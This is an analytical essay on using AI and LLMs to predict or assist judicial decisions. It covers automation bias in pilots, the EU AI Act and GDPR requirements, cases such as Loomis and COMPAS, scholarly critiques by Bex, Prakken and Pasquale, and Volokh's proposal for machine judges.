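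Districts where a fifth of judges had received the specific training resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than districts where no judges had, an increase of 6.3%. If the trained judges produced the whole increase, each would have had to resolve about 30% more cases, which seems like a lot given that they opened the chatbot once or twice a week. The estimate also relies on a single year of data after the training.

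The rate of appeals did not rise. An LLM that compared judgments from before and after the training tended to rate the later ones better more often when the judge had received access and the specific training. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the LLM's ratings about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. Neither measure shows whether the decisions were right, because an appeal can take years and a well-written judgment can reach the wrong result.

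JudgeGPT was also not a forecasting tool. Judges mainly used it for legal research and help with writing, and the training steered them towards tasks such as summarising and improving text, where mistakes are easier to spot. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what makes judges use an LLM than of whether they can tell when its advice is wrong.

### Explanations and prediction sets

Explaining a prediction may not help judges catch its mistakes. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies, mostly from outside law, in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. These included LIME-style highlights and explanations written by LLMs. Explanations seem to help more when users can check the recommendation against evidence, which is why the debt assistant cites the court file.

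The trial didn't test whether the citations helped, because the unaided students received neither recommendations nor citations. That would require a third group that saw the recommendations alone. An earlier experiment with 206 law students, which the paper also cites, tested two kinds of AI help separately. AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time students needed by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

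Citations are also more useful when a system checks requirements than when it predicts outcomes. A reviewer can open a bank statement and see whether the last payment was in March. If the system gives an applicant a 70% chance of winning, a judge can check the facts on which that prediction supposedly rests, but no passage in the case file can confirm the probability, which may be wrong even if the facts are accurate.

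Another option is to show the set of possible outcomes that conformal prediction returns, instead of a single answer. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with tasks outside law. People were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain, than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage, meaning they contained the correct answer equally often. Hullman and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, arguing that a guarantee about average coverage doesn't tell a person how to act in a particular case.

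Leaving out the probabilities is a particular problem when there are only two outcomes. A judge who sees a set containing both "violation" and "no violation" learns that the model is unsure, but not whether it gave a violation a probability of 55% or 75%. The benefit that Cresswell and colleagues found may also be smaller in court, because a set containing both outcomes rules nothing out, unlike one that narrows twenty options to three.

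### What a court pilot should measure

A court should measure the error rates of judges alone, the tool alone and the two together, and report them separately for cases in which the tool was right and wrong. Suppose a pilot randomly assigns 200 similar cases, half to judges who see the tool's answer and half to judges who don't. The tool also runs on the second half, but nobody sees the output. It is right in 80 cases out of 100 in each half:

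| Correct decisions | Judges alone | Tool alone | Judges with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right (80 cases) | 60 | 80 | 72 |
| Tool wrong (20 cases) | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| All 100 cases | 74 | 80 | 80 |

The tool raises the judges' accuracy from 74% to 80%. But in the cases where the tool is wrong, the judges' mistakes double from 6 to 12, a sign of automation bias. With the tool, the judges correct 8 of its mistakes but also reject 8 of its 80 right answers, so they are no more accurate than the tool alone.

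The pilot also needs an independent standard for what counts as right. If it uses the judge's own ruling, a judge who accepts every prediction will make the tool look perfect. Worledge and colleagues had three trained research assistants check each file independently and used the majority answer. Setting this standard is harder for a question such as whether an interference was proportionate, where qualified reviewers may disagree. The court should then publish how often they disagreed and treat those cases separately.

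Other useful measurements are the time per case, the number of wrong decisions for and against each side, and differences between groups of litigants. If the system refers uncertain cases to a person without giving an answer, the court should count these separately. It should track each judge over several months. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to advice in different ways, and examines how these differences affect the estimated benefit. A judge who sees the tool's answers in half of their cases may start to decide the other half differently, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is.

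The pilot has to be large enough to include many of the tool's mistakes. To estimate the share of those mistakes that judges correct, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, a court may need about 96 of them. If the tool is wrong in 20% of cases, judges would have to decide about 480 cases with its help, or about 960 if it is wrong in 10%. A court can reduce the number by selecting more cases that the tool gets wrong, but only in a simulation with closed cases, where a mistake can't harm anyone.

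## What courts and the law require of these systems

A tool that does well in a pilot must still meet legal requirements before a court can rely on it. In the European Union, the main source of these requirements is the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Data protection law and the European Convention on Human Rights add rights for the people affected, and national rules can forbid what EU law allows. Much of this law sets a goal, such as "appropriate" accuracy or a "meaningful" explanation, without specifying how to test whether a system meets it.

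### Which tools the EU treats as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that are legal but high-risk, and so subject to strict requirements. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. It also covers similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out for consultation in May, give examples:

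| What the tool does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Transcribes hearings or builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside point 8(a) |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts and suggests how precedents apply | High-risk |
| Drafts text for a decision from the outcomes of similar cases | High-risk |
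| Helps a party's lawyer prepare documents for the court | Outside point 8(a) |

The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks and preparatory ones, so sorting claims by type is exempt. A tool no longer qualifies as preparatory if it produces a "specific recommendation or evaluation of the case". A program that gives a judge a 70% probability of a violation does this, so it would almost certainly be high-risk. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change this, because the classification depends on what the system is for. Splitting the program into parts doesn't avoid the classification either. Software that only extracts facts from claims and groups similar ones may be exempt, but the European Commission treats it as high-risk if the same product also suggests text for the decision.

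The draft also affects more modest uses of prediction. Aletras and colleagues suggested moving applications to the front of the queue if a violation seemed very likely. In an EU court, such a tool would probably be high-risk because, under the draft, giving material a score or rank goes beyond a narrow procedural task. Another proposed use is to compare a judge's finished draft judgment with a prediction. The Act exempts tools that detect departures from earlier decisions once a person has completed an assessment. But under the draft, such a tool may not infer criteria from past decisions and propose a new assessment, which is roughly what an outcome classifier does.

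Tools for the parties and their lawyers fall outside point 8(a), even if they use the same model as a court's tool. The Act's requirements for court tools therefore don't protect a person who decides not to sue because a chatbot predicted they would lose.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use can have until August 2030 to comply.

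### Accuracy

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. In the instructions for use, the supplier must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it (European Commission, *Article 15*). The Act sets no minimum accuracy. A supplier could truthfully declare 90% accuracy on Saka's 1,000 Strasbourg cases, even though always answering "violation" would be correct in 89.8% of them.

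Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap. A system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems as published, which covers the supplier's quality management. The standard on accuracy and robustness, which Spain's AI agency AESIA identifies as prEN 18229-2, was still in development.

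Until it appears, a court can put its own tests in its contract with the supplier. The supplier should report accuracy on documents written before the decision and on cases decided after training ended, alongside the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome. It should also report calibration separately for each kind of case in which the court will use the system.

Consistency is easier to specify. For a court to be 95% confident that repeating a prompt changes the answer in fewer than 1% of cases, the supplier would have to run at least 299 randomly chosen cases twice each without any answer changing. A system that changes its answer in 1% of cases has just under a 5% chance of passing that test (0.99²⁹⁹). A pass shows only that the answers are stable, since a program that always predicts a violation would also pass.

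No test before purchase can show that a predictor will stay accurate, because nobody knows how the law will change. The court has to keep checking its accuracy, which is harder once judges use the tool. If judges tend to follow the predictions, the predictions will match later judgments more often, even if the tool has not improved. A court could hide the predictions from judges in a random share of cases and measure accuracy only in those cases. For systems that continue to learn, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system.

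### Documentation

Under Article 13, the instructions for use must allow the court to interpret the output. They must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe the system's performance for particular groups and the data used to train and test it.

The most useful facts to document about an outcome classifier are whether its text came from finished judgments, what the label "no violation" includes, and when the last training case was decided. An independent tester could then collect new cases that fit the same description and check whether the system reaches its declared score. If it does much worse, the documentation is missing something important.

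A supplier that builds its product on another company's LLM may be unable to provide all this, because it may not know which judgments were in the LLM's training data. It can still measure accuracy by testing on cases newer than that data, but its description of the data will remain incomplete.

Article 10 also requires data that are representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given the system's purpose. A record of judgments leaves out disputes that settled, so whether it is representative depends on that purpose. It may represent a judge's work quite well, because judges deal with the disputes that didn't settle, but it is a poor basis for advising someone who has just received a letter of dismissal and may still settle.

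### Human oversight

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it.

A training course and a "reject" button don't show that judges will notice a wrong prediction, though they might seem to satisfy this article. A pilot would show whether judges do if it counted separately how often they correct the tool's mistakes and how often they reject its right answers. The Act doesn't specify what share of mistakes judges should catch. Under the draft guidelines, oversight is a condition for using a high-risk system, and it doesn't make up for failing the accuracy requirement.

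### Telling the parties

When the rules on high-risk systems start to apply, Article 26 will require a court to tell people if it uses one to help make decisions about them. The best-known case about such a tool is from the United States, where Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS treated its scoring method as a trade secret.

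In *State v. Loomis* (2016), he argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how the program weighed his answers. He also objected that the score came from data about groups, not about him, and that the program took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because he could check the answers and public records that went into the score. But it ruled that judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence by themselves. It also required reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges that:

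- the company keeps its method secret
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals
- some studies ask whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
- its developers designed it for the prison and probation services, not for sentencing.

These warnings don't specify how much a judge should discount a score. Wisconsin could have answered the doubts about the program's accuracy for minority offenders and the local population by testing it on the state's own cases and comparing the errors between groups. Disclosing the formula would have helped Loomis's lawyer find out which factors affected his score, but it wouldn't have shown whether the scores were accurate.

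The trial judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Nobody can check this afterwards, and the judge may sincerely believe it and be wrong. A court could get better evidence by having judges record a provisional decision before they open the prediction, with the software logging the time of both. If the final decision is different, the parties know the prediction may have influenced it. If it is the same, the prediction may still have removed a doubt that would have led the judge to reconsider.

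Disclosure is most useful when the parties can check the output. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) describes a South African judgment from August 2026, *Absa Bank v Masina*. A bank wanted to repossess a Mercedes, and the borrower said the bank had not credited his manual payments. The judge used ChatGPT to reconcile the borrower's records with the bank's ledger, disclosed this in the judgment and confirmed having checked the result. The borrower lost, but he could check the same figures line by line for mistakes. He could not have done this if the judge had instead disclosed a predicted 70% chance that the bank would win.

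### Explaining a decision so that a person can contest it

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The court would have to explain what part the system played and what the decision mainly rested on. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists the parts of the amended Act that have their own starting dates, and Article 86 is not among them, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply to court tools until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right against a court before then.

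It is also unclear how a court would explain the system's role in one decision. A randomised trial can measure how much a system changes judges' decisions on average, but no current method can measure how much it influenced a judge in a particular case. The provisional decisions described above would give only partial evidence of that influence.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as decisions authorised by a law that includes safeguards. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, conclude that the GDPR's right to an explanation would apply only to "robot judges", while nearly all current court tools assist human judges.

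In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on the score. A forecast that judges almost always follow might count as one for the same reason. A pilot could provide evidence by comparing how often judges depart from the forecast with how often they would have disagreed without seeing it. But *SCHUFA* was about credit, and a judge who hears both sides and writes reasons is in a different position from a bank clerk. Criminal courts also come under a separate directive when they process data for a prosecution.

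In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on how the GDPR requires automated decisions to be explained. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which of her data the company had used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to the authority or court dealing with the case, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

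The phrase "actually applied" seems to require a faithful explanation rather than a merely plausible one. No current method can confirm that a highlighted passage or a written argument faithfully explains a large neural network's prediction. The Court's suggestion about different data is more practical because a court can change an input and rerun the program.

This can still mislead. Suppose a program decides small consumer claims without a judge, and it rejects one that has two defects:

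| Claim filed in time | Proof of purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rejected |
| Yes | No | Rejected |
| No | Yes | Rejected |
| Yes | Yes | Accepted |

If the program tests one change at a time, it will show the claimant no effect from either the date or the missing receipt, although together they explain the whole result. Testing pairs of changes would find the effect in this example. Twenty yes-or-no facts make a manageable 190 pairs, but over a million combinations. A case described in 5,000 words of text doesn't even have a fixed list of facts to change. With an LLM, the tester would also have to repeat each test several times.

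Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't mention AI, but it applies whether AI makes a decision or only assists the judge. It gives litigants the right to a reasoned judgment and the right to know about and comment on the material before the court. Metikoš and Van Domselaar found no case law on how these rights apply when AI assists judges. If a judge read a forecast but never mentioned it, there would at least be a question of whether the parties should have had a chance to respond to it.

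A court could test the reasons in a draft judgment by deleting every reference to the prediction and asking a lawyer who hasn't seen the case whether the remaining reasons support the result. If they don't, the judge has relied on the prediction instead of giving reasons. The prediction could still have determined the result in a judgment that passes, since a skilled writer can often justify either outcome in a close case.

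### Limits on analysing judges

Article 33 of France's justice reform law of 23 March 2019 bans the use of judges' and court clerks' identity data to analyse or predict their professional practices. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting the aim of preventing profiles that could lead to pressure on judges or help litigants choose a favourable court.

The law doesn't forbid predicting the outcome of a case or comparing one court with another. But if only one judge in a small town hears family cases, statistics on that court's family cases describe that judge's decisions. The law refers to effects as well as purposes, so good intentions may not be a defence.

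A supplier can delete the judges' names and then train a separate classifier to guess which judge wrote each text. With 13 judges who each wrote the same number of rulings, random guessing would be right about 8% of the time. A much higher score would mean that style, location or type of case still identifies the judges. Penalising the model for encoding the judge's identity, as Santosh, Xu and colleagues did for the respondent state, could make the judges harder to identify. It can't guarantee that no trace is left, because a stronger classifier might find one. The French courts would have to decide whether such traces count as "identity data".

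The AI Act may also limit the same practice. Under the Act, a system listed in Annex III is high-risk whenever it profiles people, even if its task would otherwise be exempt. The draft guidelines give the example of software that looks for unusual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Software that evaluated judges in this way for a court would probably lose its exemption too.

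### What courts allow now

The AI Act doesn't apply to courts in the UK, where the judiciary sets its own rules. In October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary described its approach as "cautious but positive" in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement prohibits using AI to determine the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI will assess new products and uses before they go ahead.

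A forecast that a judge reads but is free to ignore doesn't clearly break the rule on outcomes. But according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026), the statement also requires judges to review, verify and approve any AI output they use in their work. A judge can verify a chronology against the file or a transcript against the recording, but nobody can verify a 70% chance of winning in a single case. The most a judge could do is check the facts the program used and its record on similar cases. Read literally, the statement therefore bars judges from using such probabilities in their work.

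The judiciary has piloted AI for tasks such as summarising, transcription, redaction and building chronologies, none of which involves predicting a decision. The same is largely true of the pilots that the Ministry of Justice announced for the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. Scottish Legal News reported in June 2026 that AI assistants would analyse case material, research the law and identify cases that are ready for trial. The ministry said the assistants would play no part in judicial decisions.

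The EU draft sets a different boundary for high-risk tools. It would probably include a tool that reads the facts of a criminal case and tells the judge which precedents are relevant, even if the tool doesn't recommend a verdict. Identifying cases that are ready for trial is also a kind of prediction, and a mistake could leave a defendant waiting in custody. The ministry could test this by comparing how often trials collapse or start late with and without the tool, and by counting the cases it wrongly held back.

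India is considering stricter rules. Its Supreme Court published draft regulations for consultation on 3 June 2026, when the country's courts had more than 56 million pending cases. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026) reports that the draft would ban AI from adjudicating, sentencing, assessing bail or judging a witness's credibility, and that no authority could relax these bans. Courts could still use AI for scheduling, translation and legal research.

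The bail programs in the Wisconsin and Utah trials would be illegal under these rules however accurate they were. The legal status of a tool that predicts judgments is less certain. If its output replaced the judge's decision, that would be adjudication. If a legal research product presented the output as the share of similar appeals that succeeded, the supplier might argue that it was research. UNESCO's non-binding guidelines for courts and tribunals also include human oversight, explainability and auditability among their principles.

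### Tools in use and a challenge to one of them

Some courts have used AI in deciding cases without waiting for such rules. In February 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began using a program that recommends sentences for drug possession and rape, based on past cases. The judge or magistrate can depart from the recommendation. The developer removed race from the inputs, but that doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because other inputs may be correlated with race. Testing for unequal treatment would require keeping data on race outside the program and comparing its recommendations for defendants of different races with similar offences and records.

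Hamid Ismail, a lawyer whose client was among the first people sentenced in Malaysia with the help of an AI program that recommends sentences, objected that the country's Criminal Procedure Code did not provide for AI in court and that its use was unconstitutional. His objection concerns whether the court had the legal power to use the program, so evidence that its recommendations closely match past sentences would not answer it.

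Metikoš and Van Domselaar describe two tools that are closer to outcome prediction. One is ADELE, a pilot for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, which analyses case law and can predict how a case will end. It gives users a general account of how it works but can't explain a specific prediction. A litigant could use the general account to question whether the system suits their kind of case, but not to find out whether it misread their own facts.

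INACIA, developed for Brazil's federal audit court, uses an LLM to classify cases as "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" or "inconclusive", and gives specific reasons for each result that the parties can answer. For example, if one reason is that a complaint lacks evidence of a payment, the complainant can point to the payment record if it is in the file. But correcting the reasons may not change the classification. To find out, the court would have to add the missing fact and run the case again several times.

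## Why predicting a decision is not the same as making one

In 2018 a Dutch judge expected that judges would soon have to explain why they departed from an algorithm's prediction, and that anyone who departed too often would "have a problem". Prakken (2024), in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, rejects the underlying assumption that an accurate program outputs the normal decision and that a judge needs special circumstances to depart from it. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, go further and argue that a judge can't even learn from a bare prediction what colleagues would probably decide in the case at hand.

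### What a forecast adds to the file

Suppose a program predicts that a claimant will win, and 80% of such predictions were right in tests. The 80% describes the whole group of cases with that prediction. Applying it to a single case assumes that nothing else about the case matters, but the judge has read the file and knows much more about it.

Bex and Prakken compare this to an urn with 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. If that is all you know, you should expect to draw a red ball. But if you also know that someone put the red balls in first and didn't mix them, a ball from the top will almost certainly be blue, and it would be irrational to still put the chance of red at 80%.

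The argument shows that a judge shouldn't adopt the 80% as the probability for this case, but the prediction could still be useful. The layers in the urn have an obvious meaning, whereas a judge can give a fact too much weight or be swayed by an irrelevant one. A prediction that differs from the judge's view might then be a sign of a mistake, as a colleague's disagreement would be.

Bex and Prakken also imagine a program that is always right in clear cases and often wrong in hard ones. If 60 cases in 100 are clear and the program gets half of the other 40 right, its accuracy is 80% overall but only 50% in hard cases. A judge has to study a case to find out whether it is clear or hard, and can then ignore the prediction. Well-calibrated probabilities would help to separate the two kinds, but the highest would mostly go to clear cases, where a judge needs the least help.

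### When the judge and the program disagree

Take a judge who is right 90% of the time and a program that is right 80% of the time, with two possible outcomes and independent errors. Out of 100 cases:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 72 | 18 |
| Judge wrong | 8 | 2 |

The judge and the program disagree in 26 cases, and the program is right in 8 of those, or 31%. A judge who always deferred to the program would get 80 cases right instead of 90. The result depends little on whether their errors are independent. If both were wrong in five cases, the program would be right in 25% of their disagreements. If they were never wrong together, it would be right in 33%.

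The same table also supports showing judges the prediction. When the judge and the prediction agree, the judge is wrong in 2 cases out of 74, or 3%. When they disagree, the judge is wrong in 31%. By reviewing the 26 disagreements, the judge could therefore correct 8 of 10 mistakes. But the judge could also reverse some of the 18 correct decisions in that group, and the bail trials give little reason to expect that judges will change their minds in the right cases. A second judge who was also right 90% of the time would be a better check, disagreeing in only 18 cases and being right in 9 of them, but would cost far more.

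If the accuracies were reversed, the program would be right in 69% of disagreements, and deferring to it would help. So a court would need to know which of the two is more accurate.

### Right by what standard

In a prediction experiment, an answer counts as right if it matches the court's decision. By that standard every judge is right 100% of the time, because the judge's own decision is the label. We could say that a judge is right 90% of the time only if someone else had established the correct answers.

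As Bex and Prakken put it, "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision." Suppose the courts decided 90% of past cases correctly and a program scores 80% on a test of how often it matches their decisions. The share of its predictions that are legally correct could be anywhere from 70%, if it copied all the courts' mistakes, to 90%, if it differed from the courts in every case they got wrong.

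Bex and Prakken consider it meaningless to compare a judge with a program that predicts court decisions, because the judge decides the case while the program predicts the decision. Supporters of these programs sometimes point to medicine, where a doctor may have to consult a program that recognises skin cancer better than people do. Bex and Prakken reply that the doctor and the program perform the same task, and that examining cells under a microscope shows which of them was right.

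That seems too strong for some legal questions. In the Los Angeles debt cases, independent reviewers could establish whether a creditor's papers met the requirements. Prakken himself distinguishes programs that predict judgments from "algorithmic experts". These perform part of the judge's task, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and can be compared with the judge. But no independent test can settle whether withholding 61 printed pages from a prisoner was proportionate.

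### Fewer mistakes overall or justice in each case

In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken concede that if research showed that judges made fewer mistakes by always following a program, and the law aimed to minimise mistakes over many cases, they would see no principled reason against following it. A bank lends on this basis. It wants to limit its total losses, so it can rely on statistics about groups of customers even if these are wrong about a particular customer. Bex and Prakken think that most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case instead, and that a judge who ignored the particulars would very likely break the current rules.

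An invented example shows what is at stake. Out of 100 cases, 90 are ordinary and 10 have unusual facts. The judge is right in 85% of both kinds, while the program is right in 95% of the ordinary cases and 20% of the unusual ones:

| Expected correct decisions | Judge | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary cases | 76.5 | 85.5 |
| 10 unusual cases | 8.5 | 2 |
| All 100 cases | 85 | 87.5 |

The program makes fewer mistakes overall, but it raises the risk of a wrong decision from 15% to 80% for people whose cases have unusual facts. Litigants usually have only one case, so they can't make up for a wrong decision the way a bank can with its profits on other customers.

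Still, the 90 people with ordinary cases are individuals too, and the judge is three times as likely as the program to decide their cases wrongly. Justice in the individual case must mean more than having a human make the decision. If the court could recognise the unusual cases and send only those to the judge, it would get 94 right. Achieving this depends largely on whether the program can identify the cases it should not decide.

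Consistency is another common argument for prediction. If every judge had to follow the same program, they would all decide a given case the same way, including when the program was wrong. Its measured accuracy would rise to 100%, and lawyers might come to treat its output as the law. Even then, similar cases might not get similar decisions. A program that compares texts may treat "within three months" and "after three months" as nearly the same, although the difference can decide the case.

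Bex and Prakken conclude that only an explanation in legal terms could help a judge. The judge should read it for its content, like an article in a law journal, and ignore the fact that a program with a good test score predicted the outcome.

### Correlations in place of reasons

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, object to using AI to predict court decisions at all. They compare it to B. F. Skinner's psychology, which treats the mind as a closed box that turns inputs into outputs. A forecaster can predict a storm's path from 10,000 earlier storms without understanding the atmosphere. Predicting a judge's decisions the same way leaves out the meaning of the arguments and the judge's duty to respond to them.

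Pasquale and Cashwell mainly criticize a 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Aletras and colleagues. In that study, the group of words that best predicted outcomes under Article 8, on private and family life, included "son", "body", "result" and "russian". Pasquale and Cashwell warn that if the Court used such a model to decide which cases to hear first, it might prioritize cases that mention sons over those that mention daughters, or Russians over Poles.

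They also liken the study's 79% accuracy to accidental correlations, such as one between the length of winning words in a spelling competition and deaths from venomous spiders. This comparison is unfair because accidental correlations tend to disappear in new data, and Aletras and colleagues tested their model on cases it had not trained on. A cue that persists in new cases, such as the respondent state, is a more serious problem.

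Defenders of algorithms answer that judges' published reasons may not be their real ones either. Pasquale and Cashwell quote an assistant attorney general in Wisconsin who said of a judge's head that "it's a black box, too". They reply that judges have to explain important decisions, and that people can question judges and rebuke them for discrimination. Published reasons are also useful even when they aren't the whole truth. An appeal court can reject a bad reason, and the next litigant can demand that the court apply a good one again, but neither can do this with a correlation between "son" and "violation".

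The objection is weaker against a lawyer who uses a forecast to advise a client, since the lawyer isn't deciding anyone's rights. Pasquale and Cashwell worry about that use for other reasons, including that richer litigants can buy better tools. They therefore want all parties to have access to the important tools, and they want anyone who uses a predictive tool in a lawsuit to tell the judge and the other side.

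### When the law changes

According to Bex and Prakken, a program's test score applies to future cases only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the program was right for the right reasons.

These conditions often fail. In 2020, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling reported an average accuracy of 75% on Strasbourg cases, but only 58–68% when the program trained on past cases and predicted later ones. The Ukrainian classifier described earlier also did much worse on later cases. Neither drop reflects legal change alone. The war in Ukraine also changed what people went to court about, and a classifier can fail on new vocabulary even when the rules stay the same. The Indian contract test, where the AI services did worst on an amended rule, came closer to isolating the effect of a change in the law.

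Landmark rulings are the hardest for a model to predict, because the court departs from the pattern the model has learned. In 1986, 1990 and 1998, the Strasbourg court held that the United Kingdom did not violate the right to private life by refusing full legal recognition to transgender people. In 2002, in *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom*, it unanimously found a violation. A classifier trained on the earlier judgments would have had three closely matching examples, all labelled "no violation", and learning them well would have made it more confident in the wrong prediction.

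The judges' votes of 12–3, 10–8 and 11–9 were warning signs, but the labels recorded only the results. A lawyer who read the dissents could see that the rule was in doubt, and an LLM given the dissents might detect this too. Training on the votes instead of the results would have preserved some of this information.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such a change, because one ruling among thousands hardly affects it. The old judgments also stay in the training data with labels that no longer reflect the law. A lawyer stops relying on them, but a developer has to find and remove them, or wait for enough new judgments to outweigh them. If the judges in 2002 had followed a prediction based on their earlier decisions, the law would not have changed, and the prediction would have been counted as correct.

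### How predictions could affect later cases

Pasquale and Cashwell call predictive analytics "an engine of influence" as well as a camera pointed at the courts. Lawyers may use a forecast to decide which cases to take, and overloaded courts may use one to decide which to hear first. Later models then train on the results.

If judges defer to predictions, a wrong prediction can help make itself come true. Suppose 100 claims of one kind reach judgment each year, and judges would uphold 50 of them without seeing any predictions. A program predicts that all 100 will fail, and judges defer to it in a fifth of the cases they would otherwise have upheld. Now only 40 claims succeed, and the program's accuracy has risen from 50% to 60% without any improvement to the program. If judges treat that result as the new norm and again defer in a fifth of the cases they would have upheld, 32 claims succeed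 the following year and about 26 the year after.

Settlements can hide a program's mistakes. Suppose a €20,000 claim has a 50% chance of succeeding in court, but the program predicts 30%. Ignoring costs, parties who trust the program might settle for about €6,000 rather than €10,000. Because no judgment follows, the record never shows that the forecast was too low.

Feedback can also correct a mistake. If a program underrates a type of claim and lawyers therefore bring only the strongest claims of that type, claimants will win a larger share of the cases that reach judgment. A model trained on those judgments will rate such claims more highly, perhaps too highly.

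Pasquale and Cashwell argue that feedback is likely but don't measure it. In the bail trials, judges who saw a score agreed with it more often, which is evidence for one step of that feedback. The trials did not test what happens when a program trains on decisions it has influenced. To measure that, researchers would have to follow courts with and without a tool through several rounds of retraining, and count settlements as well as judgments.

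### The case for letting a machine decide

Human judges are an imperfect alternative. The retired judges who sentenced fictional offenders varied more than the LLMs did. Volokh (2019) writes in *Chief Justice Robots* that judges may treat people unequally by favouring the good-looking, lawyers who are their friends or campaign donors, or litigants with sympathetic but irrelevant life stories.

Courts are also slow. The American Arbitration Association's *2025 AAA Healthcare Infographic* (2026) puts the time to trial for civil cases in US district courts at 34.1 months. The association sells an alternative to the courts, and its figure isn't the usual length of a case, because many lawsuits end before trial. But a person who needs the money may accept a bad settlement rather than wait that long.

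Volokh argues that people should judge a machine by its output, not by how it produces it. His test puts a program among, say, ten average performers. All of them carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing which come from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace. For judges, the task is to write opinions, and the measure is how often those opinions persuade the panel, which might consist of retired judges.

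The program would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the result with the best opinion:

$$r^* = \arg\max_r P(M(r))$$

Here $M(r)$ is the program's best opinion for result $r$, and $P$ is how persuasive the panel finds that opinion. Volokh prefers persuasiveness to correctness as the test because experts disagree about what is correct, and a panel that accepts an opinion has in effect concluded that its result is right. He would test findings of fact differently, using recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth from evidence that the contestants don't see.

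This proposal avoids much of Bex and Prakken's criticism. The machine would give legal reasons and perform the judge's task, so it would make sense to compare the two. But persuasiveness is a weak test in close cases. A program that tossed a coin to pick the winner and then wrote an excellent opinion for that side might pass. This concern is realistic because LLMs have already argued soundly for both sides of the same appeals. Volokh relies on retired judges' long experience of resisting manipulation, but they can't notice a missing fact if they read only the opinion. A stricter test would give them the case file and the best opinion for the other side, and run the program several times to see whether it chose the same winner each time.

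Matching the average judge may not be enough either. Different judges make different mistakes, while one program used everywhere would repeat the same mistake in every similar case. But a single correction could fix that mistake everywhere, which is impossible with a thousand judges.

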